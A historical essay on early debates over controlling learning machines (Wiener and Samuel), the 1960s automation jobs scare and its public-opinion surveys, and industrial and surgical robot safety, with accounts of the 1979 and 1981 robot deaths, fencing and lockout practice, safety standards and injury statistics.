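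Speed alone doesn't prove Wiener right about whether people can stop a machine in time. A fuse cuts the current faster than anyone could decide whether it should, but nobody thinks it is out of control, because its makers foresaw the one situation in which it has to act. Speed becomes dangerous when a machine meets situations its makers haven't considered, and people build learning machines partly to deal with those. Samuel's program usually took about 30 seconds over a move, and he could restore its earlier settings by hand if the learning went wrong. A machine in charge of missiles might not give people that much time or a chance to restore its earlier settings.

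Samuel's argument also doesn't show that harm is rare. That would take accident figures, which neither he nor Wiener offered. Whether outsiders can check a machine depends on what its owner publishes. Samuel did well to describe his methods in detail and print the game in which Schaeffer later found the blunder, but nothing in his argument required him to do so.

### Wiener in 1964

Wiener's later statements were closer to Samuel's than either man's tone suggests. In February 1964, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the main danger was intellectual laziness. He said that if people let machines get the better of them, it would be suicide rather than assassination, and that machines would declare war only if people created a set-up in which they could. He also estimated, without giving a source, that people used computers intelligently in about 10%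 of cases.

By this point neither man claimed that machines had wills, but they still disagreed about whether people would hand over decisions they ought to keep. Wiener had no doubt that someone was already considering using learning machines to decide whether to push the nuclear button, but his only reason was that the idea was in circulation and he would be surprised if nobody was. He wanted computers to work out what would follow from pushing the button in many different circumstances, and to tell people when not to push it.

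The same year, in *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener took up the objection that a designer has built all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He accepted this in one sense, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of his program's habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it. However, Samuel could have understood the program and still lost because it calculated faster. His defeats do show that he couldn't work out its moves in time to counter them, which is enough to support Wiener's argument. Wiener also conceded that Samuel was no expert and had learned to win again with a little more practice.

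The book illustrates the problem of purpose with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener expected a learning machine to be just as literal. He didn't think fail-safe devices would solve this, because they are of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because they know that pumps explode.

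Wiener's own suggestions were modest. He wouldn't want to ride in the first car with automatic steering unless it had a handle that let him take over if it headed for a tree. For machine translation, he recommended that an expert human translator teach the machine and judge its work.

### Samuel in 1981

By March 1981, when Samuel was at Stanford University, his opinion of Wiener had hardened. P. R. Masani, a mathematician in Pittsburgh, had sent him a paper that Wiener wrote in 1952. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. He praised the 1952 paper as level-headed, but wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. In one draft, Samuel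 accused Wiener's followers of harming science and civilisation by blaming the computer for human failings.

The comments also give a reason to take Wiener's later views more seriously. In 1952, Wiener had written that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel explained that Wiener was calm partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, being so bulky and simple compared with the brain. Samuel then described how far chips had reduced that limit, with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre now in prospect. Wiener's reason for calm was therefore weaker by 1981 than it had been in 1952. Samuel wasn't worried, presumably because his confidence had never depended on computers being weak.

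He argued that the fears were unjustified because computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. They had, but that doesn't refute a warning about rare catastrophes. No machine started a nuclear war between 1960 and 1981. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 21 years without such a war put an upper limit of about 13% on the chance of one in any given year. Even that limit assumes that some learning machine had the power to start one, and if none did, the record doesn't test Wiener's warning.

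### Which view computer scientists held

The evidence on how many computer scientists agreed with Wiener or Samuel comes from individual statements, nearly all from the United States, and not from a survey. These statements suggest that views like Samuel's were more common among people who built the machines. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Burck placed him near the centre of the field. Robert Fano, who directed MIT's largest computing project, told *U.S. News* that a computer was like a knife, dangerous only in irresponsible hands. He thought people couldn't stop the technology but could channel it, as dams control a river.

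Wiener's worry found more support among psychologists. Ulric Neisser warned that a programmer can prepare a computer only for situations the programmer has anticipated, which matters little in technical work but a great deal in military or moral decisions. Also in *Science*, David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler pointed out that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally making the decisions. Burck objected that these warnings were based on supposition, not experience, and that competitors would soon punish any company that left its judgement to a machine. Competition may well restrain companies, but it does not protect against a mistaken nuclear launch.

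Researchers argued far more about what computers would be able to do. Simon still expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, and Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that within thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways, but neither prediction was a warning. According to Burck, newspaper columnists mainly worried that computers would put people out of work.

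## The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s and its decline

By the early 1960s the fear for jobs had spread beyond newspaper columns to politicians, union leaders and well-known academics, who thought that automatic machines might soon do most paid work. This revived the unemployment fears of the 1930s on a larger scale. Congress set up a national commission in 1964 to study the issue. When it reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8% and the alarm was fading. It is harder to say whether ordinary people had stopped worrying, because pollsters asked different groups different questions.

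### What the words meant

Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, used "automation" for devices that sense and move things without a person, and "computers" for devices that do logical and decision-making tasks very fast. He coined "cybernation" to avoid repeating both words. Automating a job usually meant redesigning it rather than building a mechanical worker. Michael wrote that someone might invent an automatic bricklayer, but that builders would more likely design houses without bricks.

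Most of the machines people feared during the scare were not robots. One of the few in Michael's report that resembled a robot was the TransfeRobot, a $2,500 arm with interchangeable fingers. It oiled eight bearings at once, in one second, at a clock factory in Illinois.

### Why worry peaked in the early 1960s

The American economy was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. In February 1961 *Time* reported that many labour experts put much of the blame on automation, although nobody had separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the slump. That May, in the speech proposing to land a man on the moon, President Kennedy also asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers.

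Striking examples made the danger look larger than it was. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a 1963 photograph in *Life* of a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. There were 180 of these machines in the country, so if every one had replaced 18 people, the loss would have been 3,240 jobs in a labour force of about 70 million. Broader estimates varied widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thought machines replaced 300,000 workers a year, while a foundation concerned with automation put the loss at 2 million jobs.

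The journalist Fred Hapgood later suggested another reason. In a 1974 essay for the *Atlantic*, reposted by Symmetrical Data Security as *Computers aren’t so smart, after all (1974)* (2023), he wrote that no forecast seemed too fantastic to Americans after a decade that had brought them television, jet travel, the transistor radio and control of polio.

The historian Andrew Meade McGee writes of an "automation panic" that gripped both the press and the public (McGee, in *Confronting Automation*). Magazines, speeches and union statements show a clear peak in concern, but these sources are much better evidence about the press than about the public.

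### What Michael and the Triple Revolution group predicted

Michael expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking at least as well as most middle-level staff were expected to. Middle managers would lose their jobs along with factory hands, and few would find other work. Service jobs would not absorb them, because shops would turn to self-service and machines would take over routine tasks. A computer that identified fingerprints could replace bank tellers. Black workers would suffer most, since they had found their steadiest work on docks and in factories and mines, where the use of machines was spreading.

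His evidence was a collection of cases. In 1960 the Census Bureau used 50 statisticians for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. Automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. Employment in the car industry had dropped from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000. The first two cases are good evidence that machines can eliminate most of the jobs in an occupation. The third is weaker because 1955 was a boom year and the later figure dates from a recession or soon after, so the drop reflects falling car sales as well as machines. As for original thinking, no machine on sale in 1982 did the work of a middle manager.

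Michael also gave a few paragraphs to the problem of controlling machines, though he devoted far more of the report to jobs. He repeated Wiener's warnings about learning machines and added the example of the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise shapes. Nobody, he wrote, could completely control or predict its behaviour.

In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution issued a memorandum that went further. The three revolutions were in weapons, automation and human rights, and the group included the economist Robert Heilbroner, the scientist Linus Pauling and the student activist Tom Hayden. A critic writing in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 reduced its case to three propositions:

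1. Cybernation breaks radically with earlier mechanisation in its economic effects.
2. Technological change has been speeding up in recent years.
3. Continuing high unemployment is the immediate, visible result.

The memorandum described much of this as already happening. It said a new era of production had begun, in which machines absorbed a growing share of resources while displaced workers came to depend on unemployment insurance and welfare. The group wanted every family to have an adequate income as a right.

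The critic thought the first proposition was false and the second was unprovable and probably false. Output per hour had grown by about 3% a year since the war, up from 2% between 1909 and 1947, but the fastest growth was on farms, at 5.7% a year from 1947 to 1959, as surplus workers left for the cities. In manufacturing, where automation should have shown up first, growth was only 2.5%. The Department of Labor had also studied 36 large industries and found that only 14 could possibly use computers to control production in the coming decade. Eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

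His evidence from a survey of ten federal agencies was weaker. Over three years, computers had displaced 1,628 of the agencies' 1,325,000 employees, and no more than 2% of those displaced, or about 33 people, had lost their jobs. But the federal government was expanding fast, so it could find other work for almost everyone. The survey also left out people the agencies would have hired if they had not bought computers, as the critic acknowledged.

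The third proposition did the group the most damage. It tied the group's case to the unemployment rate, which was already falling and could provide evidence against that case within months.

### The commission's answer

President Johnson signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5%. Its 14 members came from business, unions and universities. One of them, Thomas Watson of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company made them.

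The commission separated two questions that the scare had run together: how many people are out of work, and which people. Its answer to the first concerned demand, and some simple arithmetic makes the argument clear. Total output is the number of workers, multiplied by the hours each works, multiplied by output per hour. For small changes, then,

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour − growth in hours per worker

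*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, puts growth in output per hour at 3% a year and labour force growth at 1.9% a year over the next five years. If hours stay the same, output has to grow by about 4.9% a year to keep unemployment from rising. If output grows by 3.9%, jobs increase by 0.9% and unemployment rises by about one percentage point in a year. Machines raise the growth rate needed, but people are out of work because spending has not grown fast enough to reach it.

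The best evidence for blaming unemployment on weak demand came after the government cut taxes in early 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% even though businesses kept installing machines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that automation had made high unemployment permanent. The fall doesn't rule out a role for technology, because employment also depends on output per hour. If output per hour had still been growing at 2%, the same spending would have created more jobs. The commission blamed demand partly because demand was what a government could change.

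The commission gave technology a much larger role in its answer to the second question, saying that machines helped to determine which industries, places and people lost work. In its best-known phrase, it said that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It recommended that the government act as employer of last resort, guarantee families a minimum income, match people to vacancies by computer and help families leave declining areas. The minimum income came close to what the Triple Revolution group had demanded, although the two groups had diagnosed the problem in opposite ways.

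Akst cites a finding that the inflation-adjusted median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% among those who had not finished high school. Trade, technology and competition from new workers all contributed, so the figures don't measure the effect of machines alone.

### Horses and the commission's critics

Some economists and officials argued that the unemployed lacked the skills for the new jobs, so more spending would not help them. Conservatives used this argument against government deficits, and people on the left used it to call for a different economic system. Robert Solow, an economist on the commission, had tested the idea. If it were right, unemployment should have become more concentrated in certain regions and among the unskilled, but he found no such change between 1950 and 1960.

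In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a deeper objection, using horses as an analogy. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and they were better fed and worked less hard than in earlier decades. A commission on horses meeting in 1907 would have projected that trend forward and recommended enough spending to keep every horse employed. Cars, lorries and tractors then replaced the horses. Deficit spending could not have saved their jobs because the money would have bought more tractors, though the reviewer added that horses would have done very well if they had owned shares.

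The story shows that the commission's arithmetic assumed people would remain the best or cheapest way to do some of the extra work that higher demand creates. If they did not, more demand would not create jobs, and the important question would be how a country divides its income between workers and the owners of the machines. The reviewer accused the commission of avoiding that question. He did not claim that people were already in the horses' position, and in 1966, with employers hiring rapidly, they plainly were not.

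He also doubted that governments could manage demand as well as the commission supposed, since extra spending might only raise wages and prices. The commission's union members thought budgets and interest rates would not be enough, and regretted in a footnote that it had not called for economic planning.

### What people told pollsters

Robert Lee published the earliest of the main surveys in 1970, but *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) dates the survey itself to 1963, when the scare was at its height. Lee found two attitudes among Americans, a view of the computer as a useful tool and a view of it as an "awesome thinking machine". People who scored high on the first were neither more nor less likely to score high on the second, so a single scale from "for" to "against" could not have captured both.

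The next surveys came after the alarm about jobs had faded. In 1971 *Time* and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, sponsored a national survey. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) reports interviews with 1,030 Canadians, conducted in June 1971 for a government department that was considering computer services for the home. La Porte and Metlay surveyed a random sample of 980 adults in California in July 1972 and published the results in *They Watch and Wonder* (1973).

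David Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports answers that the magazine *Creative Computing* collected from 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975.

| Survey | Statement or question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AFIPS and *Time*, 1971 | Computers dehumanise by treating everyone as a number | 54% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Canada, 1971 | Computers make you feel people are just becoming numbers | 62% agreed |
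| Canada, 1971 | Computers will be a cause of unemployment | 70% agreed |
| California, 1972 | Have automated factories changed life for the better or the worse? | 64% better, 19% worse |
| *Creative Computing*, 1975 (adults) | Computers dehumanise by treating everyone as a number | 37% agreed, 50% disagreed |
| *Creative Computing*, 1975 (adults) | Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | 70% agreed, 13% disagreed |

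The table can't establish that fear of job losses collapsed between 1971 and 1975. A Canadian could consistently have agreed with both statements about jobs, since computers can put people out of work while creating as many jobs elsewhere. The Californians were judging factories, and their approval may have had as much to do with cheap goods as with employment.

Ahl reported a positive shift since 1971 on the statement about treating people as numbers, the only one that allows something like a comparison over time. The samples were too different for this to mean much. About a third of his respondents had training or experience in computing, and some were German. Creative Computing also printed the questionnaire as a classroom exercise in which students filled in one copy and interviewed an adult with another, which suggests that the respondents were not chosen at random. Ahl's summary is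 also unreliable on jobs. He wrote that about a quarter of people thought computers took more jobs than they created, but only 13% of adults and 23% of young people had rejected the statement about jobs.

Perry Morrison's Australian survey, published in 1983, found much concern about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over people's lives. Morrison compared it with Lee's study and suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade. Lee's respondents answered in 1963, so the gap was closer to twenty years. Australians may also have differed from Americans all along.

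The surveys are more useful as evidence of what people thought when each was taken. The Canadian researchers warned that their results covered a single point in time and could not reveal a trend. Five years after the American commission had reported, most Canadians still expected computers to cause unemployment. Only 14% thought computers could think the way humans can, although 53% thought there was almost no limit to what computers could do.

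### Why the alarm faded

Full employment best fits the timing of the scare's decline. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% to 3.8% in under five years, and warnings about the end of work are hard to sustain while employers are short of workers. Spending on the Vietnam War was expected to lower unemployment further. But if falling unemployment had been the only cause, the scare should have returned in 1975, when the rate reached 9%, and it did not return on anything like the same scale. *Creative Computing* was collecting its fairly cheerful answers about jobs in the same months. Akst says that most Americans blamed the economic troubles of the 1970s and 1980s on Japanese imports, so people who lost their jobs had something other than automation to blame.

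The machines' disappointing results probably helped keep the fear from returning. Hapgood noted that businesses had installed nearly 200,000 computers in a decade, yet output per hour had grown no faster in the 1960s than in the 1950s. Assembly lines, the most obvious target, had barely been automated. American agencies had spent $20 million on automatic translation before a 1966 review found that readable translations seemed further off than before.

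Disappointment with the technology is less likely to have started the decline. Experts knew about the failures while the scare was still going on. Lucy Eisenberg's *A Jangling Noise of Words*, published in *Harper's* in August 1965, reported that a letter-reading program called Pandemonium could read "RAT" but not "Rat". That same year, *Time* still reported that even moderate forecasts meant "nonfunctional" lives for millions. Bold promises also continued after the jobs scare ended. Researchers told Darrach (1970) that a machine able to read Shakespeare and play office politics might be 15 years away. The threat to jobs had never depended on clever machines either; the Milwaukee-Matic, for example, took its instructions from punched paper tape.

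A third common explanation is that pollution displaced automation as the main fear about technology. The Californian answers only partly support this, since pollution had joined employment as a concern without replacing it. When La Porte and Metlay asked what should decide whether to develop a technology, 72% called its effect on pollution extremely important and 61% said the same of its effect on employment. But when people had to rank the considerations, employment came first and pollution second.

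Some of the worry about computers moved to privacy. The Californians liked computerised data banks least of twelve possible technologies, even less than genetic engineering. Support for using computers to store credit ratings was 75% in the AFIPS and *Time* survey and 64% in *Creative Computing*'s. This was one of the few points on which Ahl found people less optimistic. *US weighs computers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported a Harris poll in which 60% of Americans thought computers had improved life, while slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy.

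None of this was better evidence that the machines were under control. Congress had asked the commission about production, employment and unmet social needs, not whether people could stop an automatic machine in time or how often one injured somebody. The economists proposed controlling the economy through taxes and spending. The Canadian survey was slightly more relevant because it asked about computer errors. Of its respondents, 64% said they had never noticed one in anything that came to their homes, which mostly meant bills, but only 45% agreed that computers were extremely accurate.

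Hapgood offered a different kind of reassurance, because he thought computers were too limited to threaten anyone. He had played chess against MacHack, a program at MIT, and soon found it easy to beat. In the last two games, when he was about to win, the program stopped giving its moves. A programmer looked at its record, found it going over the same losing positions repeatedly, and said there must be a bug.

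## Factory and surgical robots since 1979: deaths, safety rules and injury records

The automation scare had been about jobs, not injuries. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a note from a government research institute, reports that Japanese factories had more than 90,000 robots by 1982, on a broad definition. Some had begun to injure and kill people. Control now meant keeping workers clear of a heavy arm that moved without an operator. Two deaths, in Michigan in 1979 and Japan in 1981, made robot safety a public issue.

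### Robert Williams at Ford, 1979

Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept parts in a five-storey storage system made by a division of Litton, in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms loaded and emptied the shelves. On 25 January 1979 Williams climbed to the third level, where a cart hit him from behind and crushed him. He had gone in to investigate a malfunction, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987). Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) instead reports that he was fetching parts by hand because the automated inventory had failed. The carts were still running, and half an hour passed before anyone found his body.

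Williams's family claimed that the machine had no safeguards, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton said it had supplied a lockout system to keep the machine off while people were inside, and that Ford had let Williams in untrained and with the lockout off. In August 1983 a jury found Litton negligent and awarded $10 million. A company spokesman said the equipment was not at fault, and Litton later settled without admitting negligence. IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago* reports that the payout rose to $15 million in 1984, but Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, recorded that Litton settled for less than the jury had awarded.

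Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford and lost in both courts. Because the family had accused Litton itself of negligence, Michigan law barred the company from passing on the cost unless Ford had expressly agreed to bear it. The courts therefore never decided whether Ford had left the lockout off. The jury thought Litton had been careless in designing the machine or warning people about it, but how much of the fault was Ford's is still unknown.

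### Kenji Urada at Kawasaki, 1981

Urada, who was 37, did maintenance at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi. On 4 July 1981 he went to check a faulty robot. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but he climbed over it. The robot's arm caught him from behind, pinned him against a neighbouring machine and killed him. His colleagues did not know how to work the controls and could not stop the robot.

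Accounts differ on why the arm moved. According to press reports, Urada started it by accident. Fujimori, in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* (a Japanese paper on the special rules for industrial robots), treats the death as an example of a common pattern, in which a robot stops because of a fault, a worker steps in to fix it, and the robot suddenly resumes its normal work. In both accounts, the arm could have been working normally when it killed him.

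The local labour standards office concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the machines and that regulation was too weak. Kawasaki removed the robot and put man-high fences around the other two in the plant.

Newspapers called Urada the first person killed by a robot, overlooking Williams. The American researchers Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) also overlooked him in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. They described a death in July 1984, nearly a year after the Williams verdict, as the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States. They defined a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with many functions, and may not have thought a storage cart qualified. Any count of robot deaths depends on which machines are classed as robots.

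### How regulators and the public responded

The deaths had a clearer effect on rules than on public feeling. According to Fujimori, Japan had no safety rules specific to robots before Urada died. In 1982 the Labour Ministry surveyed 190 cases of robot use and found six robot accidents in 1981, five of which involved contact with the arm. In 1983 it required employers to fence off dangerous robots or protect workers in an equivalent way, to stop robots where possible before cleaning or repairing them, and to give special training to anyone who programmed or inspected them. Unlike boilers and cranes, robots did not need official approval of their design.

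In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated the 1984 death within about a month and that December issued a warning to employers, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*. The industry's trade association was already circulating a draft safety standard that year, so the death can't have prompted work on the standard.

News agencies reported Urada's death around the world, and the lawyer for Williams's family warned against going back to the days when factories treated people as expendable. But no poll shows whether either death made the public more worried about robots. Sanderson and colleagues found no hostility to robots at the plant where the 1984 victim had worked. Employees and union representatives told them that robots were essential for competing with foreign manufacturers, and workers were eager to learn to use them. This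 evidence comes from one plant, visited with the employer's cooperation, but it doesn't suggest that the fatal accident turned workers against the machines.

In 1985 the International Labour Organization, citing the Japanese death, attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. But Kawaguchi and colleagues reported a Japanese survey of 18 near misses in which robot faults accounted for roughly half. They also cited a 1981 trade magazine survey in which about three quarters of robots ran for less than 1,000 hours on average between failures, and more than a quarter for less than 100, which gave workers frequent reasons to climb over the fence.

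### Fences, interlocks, lockout and stop buttons

Several safeguards failed together in the 1984 death. The victim had 15 years' experience of die casting and had finished a week's robot training three weeks earlier. His robot lifted castings out of one machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate surrounded it but left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends. He got inside, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the turning robot trapped him against a steel pole, which the company had installed to stop the arm if it went out of control. The robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing on his chest. His colleagues could not free him with the robot's hand-held controller and had to fetch one from a second robot.

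Sanderson and colleagues thought the victim's behaviour might have been the major factor, because co-workers and trainers had told him to stay out. That explanation is incomplete, because the company had also left openings wide enough to walk through, and the robot could crush someone against the safety pole. After his death the company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence.

Modern practice begins with a risk assessment, which is meant to find hazards before anyone is killed. The manufacturer lists the ways the robot could hurt someone and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. It then removes hazards by design where it can, adds guards against the rest, and tells the buyer what risks remain. The employer repeats the assessment once the robot is installed, because a nearby pole, press or wall may create a new hazard. Training comes after design changes and guards because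 it works only if people remember and follow it.

The usual guard is a fence with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. A worker who has to go inside uses lockout, which means disconnecting the power and any other energy source, such as compressed air, and padlocking the power switch so that a colleague can't restart the machine. Lockout has to cover everything that can move. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes a Nebraska case in which a technician had shut off the conveyor he was repairing, but nobody had locked out the rest of the system. A robotic platform came down on a man who had stepped onto the conveyor to watch, and killed him.

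An emergency stop is the last resort, and it doesn't help people who don't know the controls, like Urada's coworkers. It also doesn't always cut the power. Kawaguchi and colleagues found that some makers used powered brakes to halt the arm quickly, and warned that a sudden stop could make a robot throw whatever it was holding.

A motionless robot may restart automatically. Kawaguchi and colleagues distinguished seven kinds of halt, including one in which the robot is waiting for a signal from another machine and will move again as soon as the signal arrives. One worker saw a still arm and climbed on to a conveyor to remove a defective part. He apparently set off a limit switch, and the arm pinned him down.

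Programming was harder to make safe because a worker often had to stand beside the arm and move it through its task with the power on. Fences and lockout could not protect that worker, so engineers relied on low speeds and careful training.

### Deaths and injuries in factories

Larry Layne of NIOSH searched the federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. In most cases, a stationary robot struck someone while operating under its own power, often during maintenance. Hackaday reports at least 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015. This higher figure covers fewer years, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of a robot-related death.

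The country had roughly a quarter of a million industrial robots in 2017. Dividing yearly deaths by that number gives about 6 deaths a year per million robots on Layne's count and about 10 on the higher one. The true average over the period was higher, since there were fewer robots in the earlier years. The number of robots in use is also a crude measure of exposure, because a fenced robot can work for months without anyone coming within reach. The hours people spend inside the fence would be a much better measure.

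Among 36 Swedish accidents that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup. Robots spend far more time in normal operation, so the risk per hour must have been much greater during the other tasks. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in Japan decades later, where most accidents happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

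The claim that a fenced robot is under control is therefore strong while the robot repeats a fixed task and everyone stays outside, but weaker once someone has to go in. The fence may also be in the wrong place. Wanda Holbrook was inspecting a faulty section of machinery at a Michigan plant when a robotic machine struck her in the head and killed her. Her husband's lawsuit alleged that the machine should not have been able to enter the area where she was working, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*.

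Injury counts are less reliable than death counts. Sanders, Şener and Chen searched the severe-injury reports that employers send to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, typically amputating fingers or fracturing the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke people's legs. Employers have to report only deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes, and the federal files leave out many states that run their own safety agencies. The search also misses any report that doesn't mention the robot.

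South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, or about 34 a year, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. All but 14 were in manufacturing. An old Swedish survey suggests how much such a total might leave out. A metalworkers' union there counted 15 accidents in 30 months among about 270 robots:

15 ÷ (270 × 2.5 years) ≈ 0.022 accidents per robot per year

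This is about one accident a year for every 45 robots. The Swedes concluded that accidents were few, but Kawaguchi and colleagues pointed out that power presses, the most dangerous machines in Japan, injured only one person a year for every 50 machines. South Korea had more than 100,000 robots for most of the later period. At the Swedish rate, those robots would have injured over 2,000 people a year, about sixty times the recorded number.

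Robots have probably become much safer since the 1970s, and the Swedish union may also have counted cuts and bruises that never reached the Korean records. The totals don't show how much of the gap each explains. Even if Korea had recorded only one injury in ten, its real rate would still be far below the Swedish one, so under-reporting would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap.

### Robots without fences

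Fences take up space and prevent people and robots from working on the same part. Japan at first exempted robots from its fencing requirement if their motors had a rated output of 80 watts or less. At the end of 2013 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare clarified that robots with more powerful motors could also work unfenced if the employer's risk assessment showed that contact would not endanger anyone, or if the robot and its installation met ISO's standards, according to a ministry leaflet.

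There are two main methods. One is to monitor the distance between the person and the robot and to slow or stop the robot before they meet. In simplified form, the smallest safe distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d + m

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the sensors and controls take to react, t_s the time the robot then takes to stop, d the distance it travels while stopping, and m a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second. The robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.3 metres:

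S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres

If the reaction time rises to 0.3 seconds, the distance grows to about 1.9 metres, so an assessment based on the faster sensor would let people come too close.

The other method allows contact but limits its force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. A moving arm's energy is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A person caught against a wall can't recoil from even a slow arm, so trapping needs separate precautions. One condition Fujimori lists is a gap of at least 500 millimetres between the arm and nearby structures, or a way to free a trapped person by hand without power.

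*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center in which researchers had a lightweight robot strike soft tissue with sharp tools. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deeply. A robot that is safe enough to work beside people while it hands over a cardboard box may therefore need a fence when it carries a screwdriver.

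The standards have moved in the same direction. The American draft of 1984 already matched the guard to the danger. It treated ropes and floor markings only as warnings and recommended a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate for more serious hazards. The first American standard, R15.06, came out in 1986, and ISO published ISO 10218 in 1992. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, and the United States adopted its text the following year. In 2016 ISO added a separate specification with force and pressure limits for contact with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 brought that material into the main standard and added cybersecurity requirements. It also uses "collaborative" to describe the application and no longer the robot, which fits the screwdriver example.

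These standards are voluntary in the United States, where OSHA has no rule specifically for robots and relies on general ones such as lockout. Compliance is a good test of a robot's design, but weaker evidence about what happens when the line jams on a night shift and the supervisor wants it running.

### Walking humanoid robots

Much less is settled about the safety of human-shaped robots that walk. A factory arm usually becomes safer when it stops, because brakes hold it still and bolts fix it to the floor. Kawaguchi and colleagues remarked in 1982 that it was unusual for a machine to need anchor bolts to stay upright. A walking robot has no bolts and must keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop button. A controlled crouch would be better, but it takes time and requires working motors and sensors.

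General principles such as risk assessment, and the physics of force and distance, still apply to industrial robots that balance actively. But engineers lacked an agreed way to show that such a robot will not fall on anyone, or that it can come to rest safely on stairs or while carrying a load. In 2025 ISO was still drafting a separate standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1.

There is also no long injury record to make up for the missing tests. Even if a thousand humanoids worked for a year without a serious injury, the rule of three means that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 serious injuries per thousand robots a year. There is therefore much less evidence that walking robots are safe among people in open spaces than that a fenced welding arm is safe.

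### Surgical robots

In surgery, the patient has to be within reach of a robot that could hurt them. Most surgical robots are arms that a surgeon steers from a console, so ISO's definition of a robot would exclude many of them. Although the surgeon is in charge throughout, the instruments can still break, burn tissue or make unintended movements.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used software to search the written reports in a public database kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They covered 2000 to 2013, during which surgeons performed an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, gives their main results:

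| Type of report | Number | Share of all 10,624 |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Patient injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |

The deaths amount to about 8 per 100,000 operations. From 2007 on, the combined rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000, so these reports show no sign that robotic surgery was becoming safer or more dangerous. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of reports. Electrical sparks accounted for 10.5%, unintended movements of instruments for 8.6%, and system or software errors for 5%. The team had to interrupt the operation in about a tenth of cases, most often to finish it without the robot.

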